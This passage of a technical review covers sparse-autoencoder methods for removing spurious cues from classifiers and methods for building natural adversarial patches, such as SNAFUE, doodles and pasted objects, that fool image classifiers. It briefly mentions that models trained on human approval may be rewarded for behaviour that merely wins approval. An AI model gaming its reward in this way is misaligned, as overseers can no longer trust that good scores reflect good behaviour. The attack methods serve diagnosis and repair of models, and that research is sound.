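The last column follows from the first two. Let $a_1$ be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $a_2$ the accuracy on male nurses and female professors. In the second pair of groups, an answer matches the person's gender exactly when it is wrong about the profession. The profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$ are therefore

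$$P = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{a_1 + (1 - a_2)}{2}$$

which gives $a_1 = P + G - \tfrac12$ and $a_2 = P - G + \tfrac12$. Before ablation, the classifier was right about 99.3% of male professors and female nurses, and wrong about three quarters of everyone else. SHIFT raised $a_2$ to 84.5%, but it also lowered $a_1$ to 92.5%. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because gender had been helping with these people. Retraining raised $a_1$ to 95.1% and $a_2$ to 91.1%.

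Ablating the latents that people had marked gave the same overall accuracy as ablating those chosen with balanced data, but accuracy on the worst group was 13 points higher. This is possibly because some latents with a large effect on gender accuracy also help to recognise a profession, and a person who reads them will not mark them.

However, the researchers knew that the cue was gender when they read the latents. SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge in principle, but someone who didn't suspect gender might have marked fewer latents.

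### Turning SHIFT into a score for SAEs

If SHIFT works better with a better SAE, its success can serve as a measure of SAE quality. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated it for this purpose and called the resulting test spurious correlation removal. They train a linear probe on biased data and rank the latents by

$$I_i = (p \cdot w_i)\,\big(\bar z_i^{(1)} - \bar z_i^{(0)}\big)$$

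where $p$ holds the probe's weights, $w_i$ is the latent's direction, and $\bar z_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar z_i^{(0)}$ are its average activations on the two classes. The left-hand factor is how far one unit of the latent moves the probe's output. The other factor removes latents that are equally active on both classes.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then replaces the human judge. It sees the five passages that most activate a latent and the five tokens that the latent most promotes, and rates from 0 to 4 how closely the latent relates to each concept. It often gave related latents a 0, so the researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as related. They compared its ratings with 60 examples they had labelled by hand and adjusted the instructions where the two differed. Agreement on these same examples was then moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement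 and 1 is perfect agreement.

After ablating the latents judged irrelevant, they compute

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the accuracies on balanced data before and after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on the intended property without the cue. The score is the share of the gap that ablation closes. Marks and colleagues' result without retraining would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) \approx 0.86$.

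On Gemma-2-2B, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored higher than standard ReLU SAEs. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The best SAEs of these two designs had 20 to 100 latents active per token. A single SAE of either design could do well, whereas Marks and colleagues had used standard SAEs throughout the model.

One weakness of the score is that it uses only overall accuracy. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the latents marked by people and those chosen with balanced data would both score 0.86, even though their worst-group accuracies were 76.0% and 62.9%. The score also depends on how many latents the researchers ablate. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger models needed more, and they had no principled way to choose the number. When the biased classifier is already nearly as accurate as the oracle, the denominator is small, so a chance difference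 in accuracy can change the score a lot.

A faster variant drops the judge and ablates the latents that most affect a probe for the cue. It takes seconds, and in the best SAEs, the judge rates most of the latents this variant picks as interpretable. But it needs labels for the cue, so it measures whether an SAE isolates a known cue, whereas SHIFT was meant to work without knowing the cue in advance.

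### When the SAE has no latent for the cue

Ablation can remove only what the SAE represents. Suppose a linear classifier with weights $p$ reads an activation vector $x = \sum_i z_i w_i + b_{\text{pre}} + e$, where $e$ is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The classifier's score, leaving out its own constant, is

$$p \cdot x = \sum_i z_i\,(p \cdot w_i) + p \cdot b_{\text{pre}} + p \cdot e$$

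Setting latents to zero deletes terms from the sum and leaves $p \cdot e$ unchanged. If $e$ differs between biographies of men and women, the classifier can still use gender. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, $e$ accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Even a small share could be enough, because $e$'s share of the variance doesn't measure how much information it contains about gender.

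Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, created this problem deliberately by keeping only 4,096 of the 32,768 latents in each SAE. They also tested specialising the SAEs as a remedy. They used five example biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from the Pile, then trained the existing SAEs further on that text.

| SAEs | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
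|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| Cut to one eighth | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Cut to one eighth, then specialised | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With the cut-down SAEs, gender accuracy stayed at 68.2%, so much of the cue remained. Retraining didn't help overall, and profession accuracy fell from 80.5% to 80.0%. This makes sense because gender still predicts the label perfectly in the training data, so a retrained classifier will use any trace of it that is left. Specialising the cut-down SAEs restored most of the lost performance.

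The 12.5-point gain on the worst group from specialising full-size SAEs is harder to interpret. Muhamed and colleagues ranked latents by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, without human judgement, and chose how many to ablate, from 1 to 200, by profession accuracy on development data. Their figures for ordinary SAEs are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement. Some of the gain may therefore come from how Muhamed and colleagues selected latents. The gain shrinks to half a point after retraining.

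Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined several SAEs in two ways. They tried boosting, in which each new SAE learns to reconstruct the error left by the earlier ones, and naive bagging, which averages SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. They used eight SAEs on one layer of Pythia-70M, ablated 20 latents related to gender, and compared the results with those from one large SAE with as many latents as the eight combined.

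Boosting had the highest average score on all four pairs of professions, but its 95% interval overlapped with the large SAE's on every pair. For professors and nurses, boosting scored 0.066, compared with 0.047 for the large SAE and 0.021 for bagging. On the other three pairs, boosting scored between 0.013 and 0.045. Even the best result closed less than 7% of the gap to the oracle, so none of these SAEs came close to removing the cue. Twenty latents in one layer may be too few. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging does badly because its SAEs contain many near-copies of the same gender latents, so removing 20 leaves the others in place.

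### CircuitLasso and larger models

Estimating the effect of every latent at many places in a large model takes time. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a cheaper method called CircuitLasso. For the biographies, it records the latents of a single layer and fits a sparse regression that predicts the label $y$ from them:

$$\min_\beta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(y,\ \beta \cdot z) + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

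A person inspects the latents with the largest weights, and the researchers ablate those related to gender. The regression needs no backward passes through the language model.

On Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso took 36.5 seconds, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT. On Gemma-2-9B, it took 107.4 seconds, compared with 908.4 for SHIFT. These times leave out the human work, which probably takes longer. At a minute per latent, reading the 71 latents that SHIFT selected on Gemma-2-9B would take over an hour, and reading CircuitLasso's 59 would take just under an hour.

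Accuracy on Pythia-70M was similar for the two methods. The results on the larger models are more informative:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, profession | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, profession | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
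| Sparse probing on latents | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Oracle | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Ablation alone did much worse here than on Pythia-70M. It had mostly removed the gender cue, since gender accuracy on Gemma-2-2B was 51.6% after SHIFT and 50.7% after CircuitLasso. Retraining raised profession accuracy above 94%, so information about the profession was still available. The old classifier had probably learned weights that suited the original activations but not the edited ones. Retraining therefore seems necessary for these models.

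Concept bottleneck probing was well behind SHIFT on Pythia-70M but nearly matched the retrained methods on Gemma-2-9B. On the worst group, it equalled CircuitLasso and beat SHIFT by about a point. SHIFT's lead over this simpler method in the original experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the two compare on larger models.

### Graffiti on freight cars

Neuhaus and colleagues had found that ImageNet classifiers take graffiti as a sign of a freight car. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a way to find such a cue inside a vision transformer from a single photograph. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the activations that each layer passes to the next. To trace an answer, they start with the three latents in the last layer that contribute most to the class, and work backwards. A latent $u$ in one layer is important if it strongly affects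 the output through a latent $d$ that they have already selected in the next:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - \tilde u)$$

Here $m$ is the class's logit minus the average logit of all classes, and $\tilde u$ is the latent's median activation. The researchers average activations over the image's patches so that the result is small enough for a person to read.

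For one photograph of a freight car, the selected latents included one for freight cars, which received input from latents for graffiti, containers and wheels in the previous layer. The researchers ablated one spurious latent for each of seven classes, including the graffiti latent for freight cars. They then used Neuhaus and colleagues' test, which compares photographs of the object with photographs of the cue alone.

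| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| With spurious latents ablated | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| With SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

The ablation achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's gain, even though it used only one image and SpuFix analyses all the training images of a class. A latent found in one photograph evidently responds to the same cue in many others.

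But removing a known cue is easier than finding an unknown one. Neuhaus and colleagues had already shown that these seven classes had spurious cues, and the researchers chose photographs that contained them. The small loss of accuracy could also matter more than it seems. ImageNet's standard test has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes, so a drop of 0.001 is about 50 extra mistakes among 50,000 photographs, and the average doesn't show whether a few classes account for most of them.

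### When a latent carries more than the cue

Ablating the latent for a spurious cue is a sound repair only if that latent does nothing useful. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) gives a counterexample from an image classifier with ten classes. One latent was active on tower-like structures, both on churches and on old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it left accuracy on churches largely unchanged but lowered accuracy on petrol pumps. Someone who saw only the label "tower" might well have judged the latent irrelevant to petrol pumps and removed it, making the classifier worse at recognising them. Suppressing the latent also slightly improved accuracy on chainsaws, an effect that would be hard to predict from the label.

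SALVE differs from ablation because it edits the classifier's weights permanently, so the SAE isn't needed afterwards. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight from activation $j$ to class $i$, and $c_j$ is entry $j$ of the chosen latent's direction, the new weight is

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\cdot\max\big(0,\ 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the latent instead. With $\alpha = 2$ and $|c_j| = 0.3$, the weight falls to 40% of its original value. Suppressing the main latent for churches this way reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero, with little effect on other classes. Editing weights using a single example image and steering activations with the same SAE latent both worked equally well. Disabling a class is also easier than removing a cue while keeping the class.

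SALVE's permanent edit reduces weights for every image, whereas ablation subtracts a latent's contribution only when the latent is active. Any other feature that shares the activations those weights act on will also lose influence, which is a particular concern where superposition makes features overlap.

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove gender from CLIP's representations of celebrity photographs without losing information about hair colour. Using images labelled by gender, they found the SAE latents that differed most between men and women, set them to zero, and replaced CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. A measure of gender bias in image search fell from 0.114 to 0.061. But for the worst-performing combination of gender and hair colour, the AUC for hair colour also fell, from 0.755 to 0.528, where 0.5 is guessing.

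Masking the latents may not account for all of this, because the method also discards the SAE's reconstruction error, which may contain information about hair colour. Adding the error back, as Stevens and colleagues do, would separate the two effects.

Bărbălau and colleagues did better by using the SAE only to find a direction $v$ for gender, and then removing that direction from the original activations:

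$$x' = x - \frac{v \cdot x}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

This projection lowered the bias measure to 0.035 and left the AUC at 0.629. A gentler version, which interpolates the SAE's encoder weights before computing $v$, kept the AUC at 0.752 but lowered the bias measure only to 0.079. The stronger projection removed more of the cue but also lost more of the information about hair colour.

### Repairs that use balanced data

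SHIFT's main attraction is that, unlike most other repairs, it needs no examples in which the cue and the label disagree. Last-layer retraining, for example, keeps the trained network but fits a new last layer on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. This can work because a network that relies on a cue has often also learned the intended property, and a new last layer can give that property more weight.

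The oracle in Marks and colleagues' experiment amounts to last-layer retraining, because it is a linear classifier on the same language model, trained on balanced data. It reached 93.0% accuracy overall and 91.9% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. An engineer with plenty of balanced data could therefore have done about as well without training SAEs or inspecting 67 latents. If there were only a few male nurses and female professors to train on, the new last layer would probably be less accurate, and SHIFT might be worth the effort.

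Linear concept erasure changes the activations so that a linear classifier can no longer detect a concept in them. Removing a single direction, as in the CLIP experiment, is a simple version. Belrose and colleagues introduced a more thorough method, LEACE, in 2023. It guarantees that, at least on the data used to fit it, no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited activations better than a constant guess would. Because LEACE acts on the whole activation vector, it also edits the part that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

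Erasure, however, needs labels for the cue, and in the professor-and-nurse training set everyone labelled "female" is also labelled "nurse". Erasing everything that predicts gender would therefore also erase everything that predicts profession. An engineer who knows that gender is the cue could use other text, such as biographies of lawyers and teachers of both sexes, to learn what to erase. This wouldn't require any examples of male nurses. SHIFT should have a clearer advantage when nobody knows the cue in advance.

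Balanced data is sometimes impossible to get. Marks and colleagues mention tasks where each class comes from a different source, such as when scans of sick and healthy patients come from different hospitals. They also mention language models trained on human approval, where good behaviour and behaviour that merely wins approval may get the same reward.

In these cases SHIFT can still repair a classifier, but it is hard to tell whether the repair worked. The researchers used balanced data to find that retraining helped on Gemma-2-2B and failed with the cut-down SAEs. Accuracy on the original training set would not have shown this difference, because a classifier that relies entirely on gender scores perfectly on it. One check that needs no new labels is to swap "he" and "she", as well as first names, in the training biographies and see whether the classifier's answers change. This can expose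 a failed repair, but it tests only the signs of gender that someone thought to swap.

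## Building adversarial images from natural objects

In a copy/paste attack, someone pastes one natural image into another and the classifier gives a wrong answer. One example is the Ferrari image that the classifier labeled "horse" once it carried a source tag. People can name a pasted object, unlike faint pixel noise. If the same object fools the classifier in many photographs, an engineer learns something specific about the classifier, such as that adding a baseball can make it label a whale as a shark. Choosing the object is the hard part, because there are far too many combinations to try by hand.

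### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, chose objects by looking at a map of a classifier's features. Their classifier was InceptionV1, which applies the same neurons to many overlapping patches of a photograph and so produces an activation vector for each patch. They mapped one layer at a time:

1. Run one million ImageNet training photographs through the network, and record one activation vector from each, at a random position.
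2. Reduce each vector, which may have 512 entries, to a point on a flat map. They used UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Make a feature visualisation of each average.

The result is an activation atlas. In the atlas for a middle layer of InceptionV1, one region shows animal heads. The regions below it show fur, then legs on various kinds of ground, then sand and water. Each cell represents a combination of neurons that often activate together, and these combinations can be easier to recognise than what a single neuron responds to.

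The researchers also estimated how much each activation vector $h$ added to the logit $f_k$ of each class, approximating this as $h \cdot \partial f_k / \partial h$. To compare two similar classes, they kept the activations that contributed strongly to those classes and arranged them by the difference between the two contributions. If a cell favours one class but looks like something unrelated to it, that thing is a candidate for an attack.

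When the researchers compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found a detector on the shark side that seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. It also contributed to several classes of ball, most of all "baseball". When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball". A round, shiny, metallic pattern that contributed strongly to "steam locomotive" also favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel", apparently because the network used the same detector for air tanks.

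The researchers then tested ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 40% of the photographs. This rose to about 50% when they chose the best of four corners and the best size for each photograph. If each corner had offered an independent 40% chance, at least one would have worked on 87% of the photographs ($1 - 0.6^4$). The actual gain was much smaller, so success probably depends more on the photograph than on where the patch goes.

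The baseball patch also covers part of the picture, and hiding the whale could change the network's answer by itself. The researchers therefore compared each patch with a patch of random noise. This control is fairly weak because noise differs from a baseball in almost every way. A different ball of the same size would be a stricter test of whether the stitching matters.

Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and they note that many pairs of classes yield no such patches. They also say that ordinary adversarial patches, which an attacker optimises pixel by pixel, work far more reliably. An atlas contains only averages of activations from real photographs, so a person has to think of attacks that use unfamiliar combinations, such as a baseball next to a whale, with little help from the atlas.

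### Formulas that describe neurons

The viewer of an atlas also has to name what each cell represents. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, left the naming to software. They used a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,105 concepts, such as "water", "house" or "blue". For each neuron, they took the set $M$ of pixels where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared this with the set $C$ of pixels that fit a description:

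$$\mathrm{IoU}(M, C) = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

This score, the intersection over union, is 1 if the two sets coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The software starts with single concepts, joins them to others with AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten best formulas at each step.

In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, one neuron's best single label was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the score to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. The average score over all neurons rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, so even the longer formulas match the neurons only loosely.

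These neurons feed directly into the logits, so Mu and Andreas looked for large weights on neurons whose formulas included something irrelevant to the class. One neuron that raised the score for "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron raised the score for "swimming hole" and responded to water that was not blue. Colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto".

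The blue water also fooled other networks trained on the same photographs, which suggests that the cue came from the data. The igloo did not fool them, so that cue was probably a quirk of the original ResNet-18. The igloo attack was fairly reliable on that network unless the igloo was too small. A similar attack that changed the prediction from "street" to "fire escape" was less reliable.

The method also works on text if the concepts are words and parts of speech. Mu and Andreas applied it to a natural language inference model, which classifies the relation between two sentences as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". One neuron was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it made the model more likely to answer "contradiction". The model correctly answered that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a sentence about three women preparing a meal in a kitchen. When the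 researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model answered "contradiction". The correct answer is "neutral", since someone else might be cooking too.

The place classifier was somewhat more accurate on inputs that activated well-described neurons (a correlation of 0.31), while the text model was less accurate on such inputs (−0.60). The text model's result may arise because a few words rarely determine whether one sentence follows from another, so a neuron that a short formula describes well probably reflects a shortcut. Such neurons are good starting points for building adversarial inputs.

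La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, showed how much these formulas leave out by describing only a neuron's highest activations. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. Mu and Andreas had judged that 31% of 128 sampled neurons responded to unrelated concepts. Across all activation levels, La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% did, though they stress that such judgements are subjective. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths.

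An igloo may therefore be only one of several objects that activate the "clean room" neuron. The others may be less useful to an attacker, because a weaker activation adds less to the class score. In the lowest activation range, nearly all the formulas were lists of colours and other very general concepts. The researchers found the same kind of formula in untrained networks, so these formulas probably don't describe anything the network learned.

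### Optimising a patch first

A person using an atlas or a formula has to guess which feature will matter in a particular kind of photograph. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) instead optimised a synthetic patch that fooled the classifier, then looked for a natural object that resembled it.

If they had optimised the pixels directly, the patch would probably have looked like noise. They instead used BigGAN, a network that generates images, and optimised a change $\delta$ to its internal activations. The generator turns such a change into shapes and colours that people can describe. The objective is

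$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{CE}}\big(C(a),\,y\big) + L_{\text{reg}}(a)\Big], \qquad a = A(x,\delta,t,l)$$

$A$ generates the patch, applies a random transformation $t$ such as a rotation or blur, and inserts the patch at a random position $l$ in a random photograph $x$ to produce the image $a$. $C$ is the classifier under attack, and $y$ is the wrong class the attacker wants. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that $C$ gives to $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs, transformations and positions, so a patch that works only in one corner of one photograph scores badly.

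A patch that looked like a fly could make the classifier answer "fly", but this would reveal no fault. The researchers therefore added terms that disguise the patch as something else:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(a) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(a) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{logistic}}\big(D(P(a))\big) + \lambda_3 H\big(C'(P(a))\big) - \lambda_4 L_{\text{CE}}\big(C'(P(a)),\,y\big)$$

$P(a)$ is the patch on its own, resized to fill an image, and the numbers $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ set the weight of each term.

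- $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Penalising it discourages fine, noisy patterns.
- $D$ is a network trained to tell generated images from real photographs. Its term is large when the patch looks fake.
- $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities from a second classifier, $C'$. It is low when $C'$ is confident in a single class, so this term favours patches that look like something in particular.
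- The last term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as $C'$ finds the target class $y$ less likely. This discourages patches that look like the target.

The disguise doesn't always work. One patch targeting the class "pufferfish" looked like a crane (the wading bird), but its colours and pattern also resembled a pufferfish's. Casper and colleagues suspect that the resemblance is stronger when the patch is small, as it is during an attack.

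The researchers made 250 disguised patches with the full method and 250 with each of six simpler versions. Patches optimised pixel by pixel were the least effective. As a baseline, the researchers shrank natural photographs of the target class to patch size, a sixteenth of the image, and pasted them into random photographs. At that size they had little effect, and the classifier, a ResNet-50, gave the target class an average probability of only 0.0024.

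### A bee and a traffic light

Casper and colleagues found a real counterpart to the invented example of a bee that became a "fly" because of coloured discs. They optimised patches, without the disguise terms, to make the classifier mistake bees for flies. The patches contained coloured circles that reminded the researchers of traffic lights, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light next to a bee. The classifier's answer changed from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97%.

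This step from synthetic to natural images matters because an optimised patch might contain a hidden pattern that people overlook. The coloured circles could then be a side effect rather than the reason the patch worked. A photograph of a traffic light is very unlikely to contain the same hidden pattern.

But the example doesn't establish how often the attack works. The classifier was not very sure about the bee even before the object was pasted in. For this attack and most of the others, the researchers tried up to ten natural images. They then displayed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the pasted object most raised the target class's probability. These examples show that the mistake is possible, but an average over the six is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a typical bee photograph.

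In another attack, a blue object made the classifier mistake an Indian elephant for an African one. Yet the researchers' feature visualisations of African elephants contained no more blue than those of Indian elephants. A feature visualisation includes whatever raises the class score, so two similar classes can produce nearly the same image. The optimised patch, by contrast, had to work on photographs that already contained an Indian elephant, so it could exploit a small difference between the classes.

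To test synthetic patches in the physical world, the researchers also generated 100 disguised patches, printed the ten with the highest average target probability, and photographed each one beside nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a backpack. Across the 90 photographs, the classifier gave the target class an average probability of 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. The large spread suggests that some combinations worked well and many barely worked. Because the photographs reuse the same ten patches and nine objects, they are weaker evidence than 90 separate tests. They show that the patches can still work after being printed and photographed, but they don't test whether a real traffic light behind a real bee would have the same effect.

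Synthetic patches can also help repair a classifier. For five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, the researchers trained the network on 1,024 images, half of them with adversarial changes. They split the altered images equally between the two classes so that the network could not use the presence of a patch as a new shortcut. Training with patches raised accuracy at telling the two classes apart by an average of 60 percentage points, compared with about 32 for two other ways of altering the images.

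### Doodles that people can copy

A few pen strokes can fool a classifier, so an attacker doesn't always need a photograph of an object. In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) optimised smooth black curves on top of photographs until the classifier gave any wrong answer, then reduced the area the curves covered. During optimisation they shifted and distorted the curves at random, because a person copying them by hand would not place them exactly.

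They started with 400 photographs for each classifier and recruited 20 people to copy the successful doodles. The table shows how many photographs with doodles fooled the classifier.

| Classifier | Curves | Drawn by the computer | Copied by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 of 400 | 52 of 400 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 of 400 | 208 of 400 |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 1 | 53 of 400 | 35 of 400 |
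| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 of 400 | 131 of 400 |

Most of the successful doodles still worked after someone copied them by hand. Some could also be turned into simple rules. Drawing three small circles on a helicopter made the ResNet-50 classify it as an airplane, and drawing one line on a wrench made it classify the wrench as an umbrella. The researchers applied these rules to new photographs and fooled the classifier again, but they give only examples, not a success rate.

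In every condition, fewer than 30% of the hand-copied doodles that fooled one of the two classifiers also fooled the other. The rules therefore seem to describe particular networks more than cues in the training data that any network would learn.

Heatmaps suggest that some doodles work by hiding the part of an object that the classifier relies on. In one photograph, the classifier had recognised a crab mainly from its lower left part. The doodle covered that part, and the heatmap moved to a leg that looked like an ant's. This would explain why the classifier's answer changed to "ant", and why the doodle's curves did not have to look like an ant themselves.

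### SNAFUE

Finding the traffic light required a person to look at synthetic patches and think of a similar object. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step. Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), compares images by their activations in the network under attack, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For a chosen source class, such as "envelope", and a target class, such as "carton", it works as follows:

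1. Optimise 30 synthetic patches that make photographs of the source class look like the target class to the network, and keep the best ten.
2. Run these ten patches and 265,457 natural images through the network, and record each one's activations in the layer before the logits.
3. Find the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch. Leave out any image for which the target class is among the network's top ten answers.
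4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the target class's probability most.

Step 3 measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $u$ comes from a natural image and $v$ from a synthetic patch. Before making the comparison, the researchers reduce the influence of neurons whose activations vary widely among the ten synthetic patches. If neuron $j$ has mean activation $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ over these patches, its entry in $v$ gets the weight

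$$w_j = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{s_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

For example, a neuron with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75. A neuron that all ten patches activate about equally gets a weight close to 1, because it is more likely to contribute to the patches' effect.

The natural images need no labels, and the network has to process them only once for all attacks. Pasting each one into 50 photographs for every pair of classes would take far longer. Optimising the synthetic patches takes most of the remaining time.

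The researchers knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers: three from Carter and colleagues, three from Hernandez and colleagues, and three from the earlier work on optimised patches. Using SNAFUE, they found successful natural patches for all nine pairs of classes, in most cases with features similar to those in the original attacks.

The larger tests used new pairs of source and target classes. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers tried to make the network mistake photographs of that class for each of the five classes it most confused with it. They also tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, to represent the danger of a car failing to detect a pedestrian. A patch's success rate is the share of source photographs that the network assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigns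 to that class without the patch.

| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs in which some patch fooled the network at least once | 4,999 | 87 |

For comparison, the researchers cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4% had a success rate of at least 50%, a larger share than for SNAFUE's patches. The comparison is demanding because an envelope with part of a carton pasted on it does contain part of a carton. SNAFUE's patches showed other things and still came within a few points of that figure, which suggests that the network easily confuses similar classes.

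It is less clear how much the synthetic patches contribute to this success. When the researchers varied the settings on 100 pairs, screening more natural images improved the results, but making more synthetic patches did not. They think this is because the synthetic patches for a pair tend to be near-copies of each other. To measure what the similarity search adds, they could screen 300 randomly chosen natural images and see how well the best ten work. They also seem to have used the same 50 photographs to choose the best patches and to measure their success, which would make the success rates somewhat too high.

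With clothing and traffic, most synthetic patches fooled the network on more than half the photographs, but only one natural patch did. The network can therefore make these mistakes. Either the image collection lacked objects that would cause them reliably, or the similarity search missed those objects, or making the network confuse unrelated classes takes a pattern that natural objects don't have.

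Many of the successful patches for similar classes had an obvious theme. Patches of cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and patches of children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. These associations probably come from the training photographs, since cats like to sit in boxes and children ride tricycles. Other associations are harder to explain from the training data. Black and white birds pushed the network's answer towards "killer whale", and red or orange cars pushed it towards "fiddler crab". The researchers attribute these to the network representing different things in similar ways, as with the baseball and the shark.

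A person still has to name the theme. The team tried to automate this too, by having one model caption the ten patches and ChatGPT summarise the captions. This worked for cats and children. For the black and white birds, the summary included birds but not their colouring, which presumably made them resemble killer whales. The captioning model dates from 2022, and newer ones would probably capture more detail.

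### What a successful paste proves

If pasting an object into many photographs changes the model's answer, adding that object is enough to cause the mistake in photographs of that kind. This is stronger evidence of what causes the model's answers than a neuron's label, which Mu and Andreas warn against treating as proof.

When a pasted object fools the network, the result doesn't show which of the object's qualities caused the mistake. To make the network mistake one reddish-brown dog breed, the redbone, for another, the vizsla, SNAFUE chose pictures with brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Any one of these, or a combination, could be responsible. An engineer could find out by changing one quality at a time, such as by pasting in a brown animal on a grey background. In the bee example, a black-and-white traffic light would test whether the colours matter, and three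 coloured balls would test whether the object has to be a traffic light.

Some apparent mistakes are also hardly mistakes. SNAFUE made the network mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants by pasting African elephants into the images. The African elephants had passed the filter because "Indian elephant" was not among the network's top ten answers for them, but "elephant" would be a reasonable answer for the combined image. Similarly, "baseball" correctly names the large baseball next to the whale. A classifier that must give one answer per image has to choose between the two objects, so its answer is clearly wrong only if it names neither.

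As with the source tag, the attack doesn't show which feature in the network is responsible. To test whether the detector for stitching and teeth explains the baseball attack, someone could ablate it and paste the baseball in again. If the network still classified the image as "grey whale" and other attacks still worked, the detector would very probably be the cause. If the classification still changed to "great white shark", the baseball would also be acting through other features.

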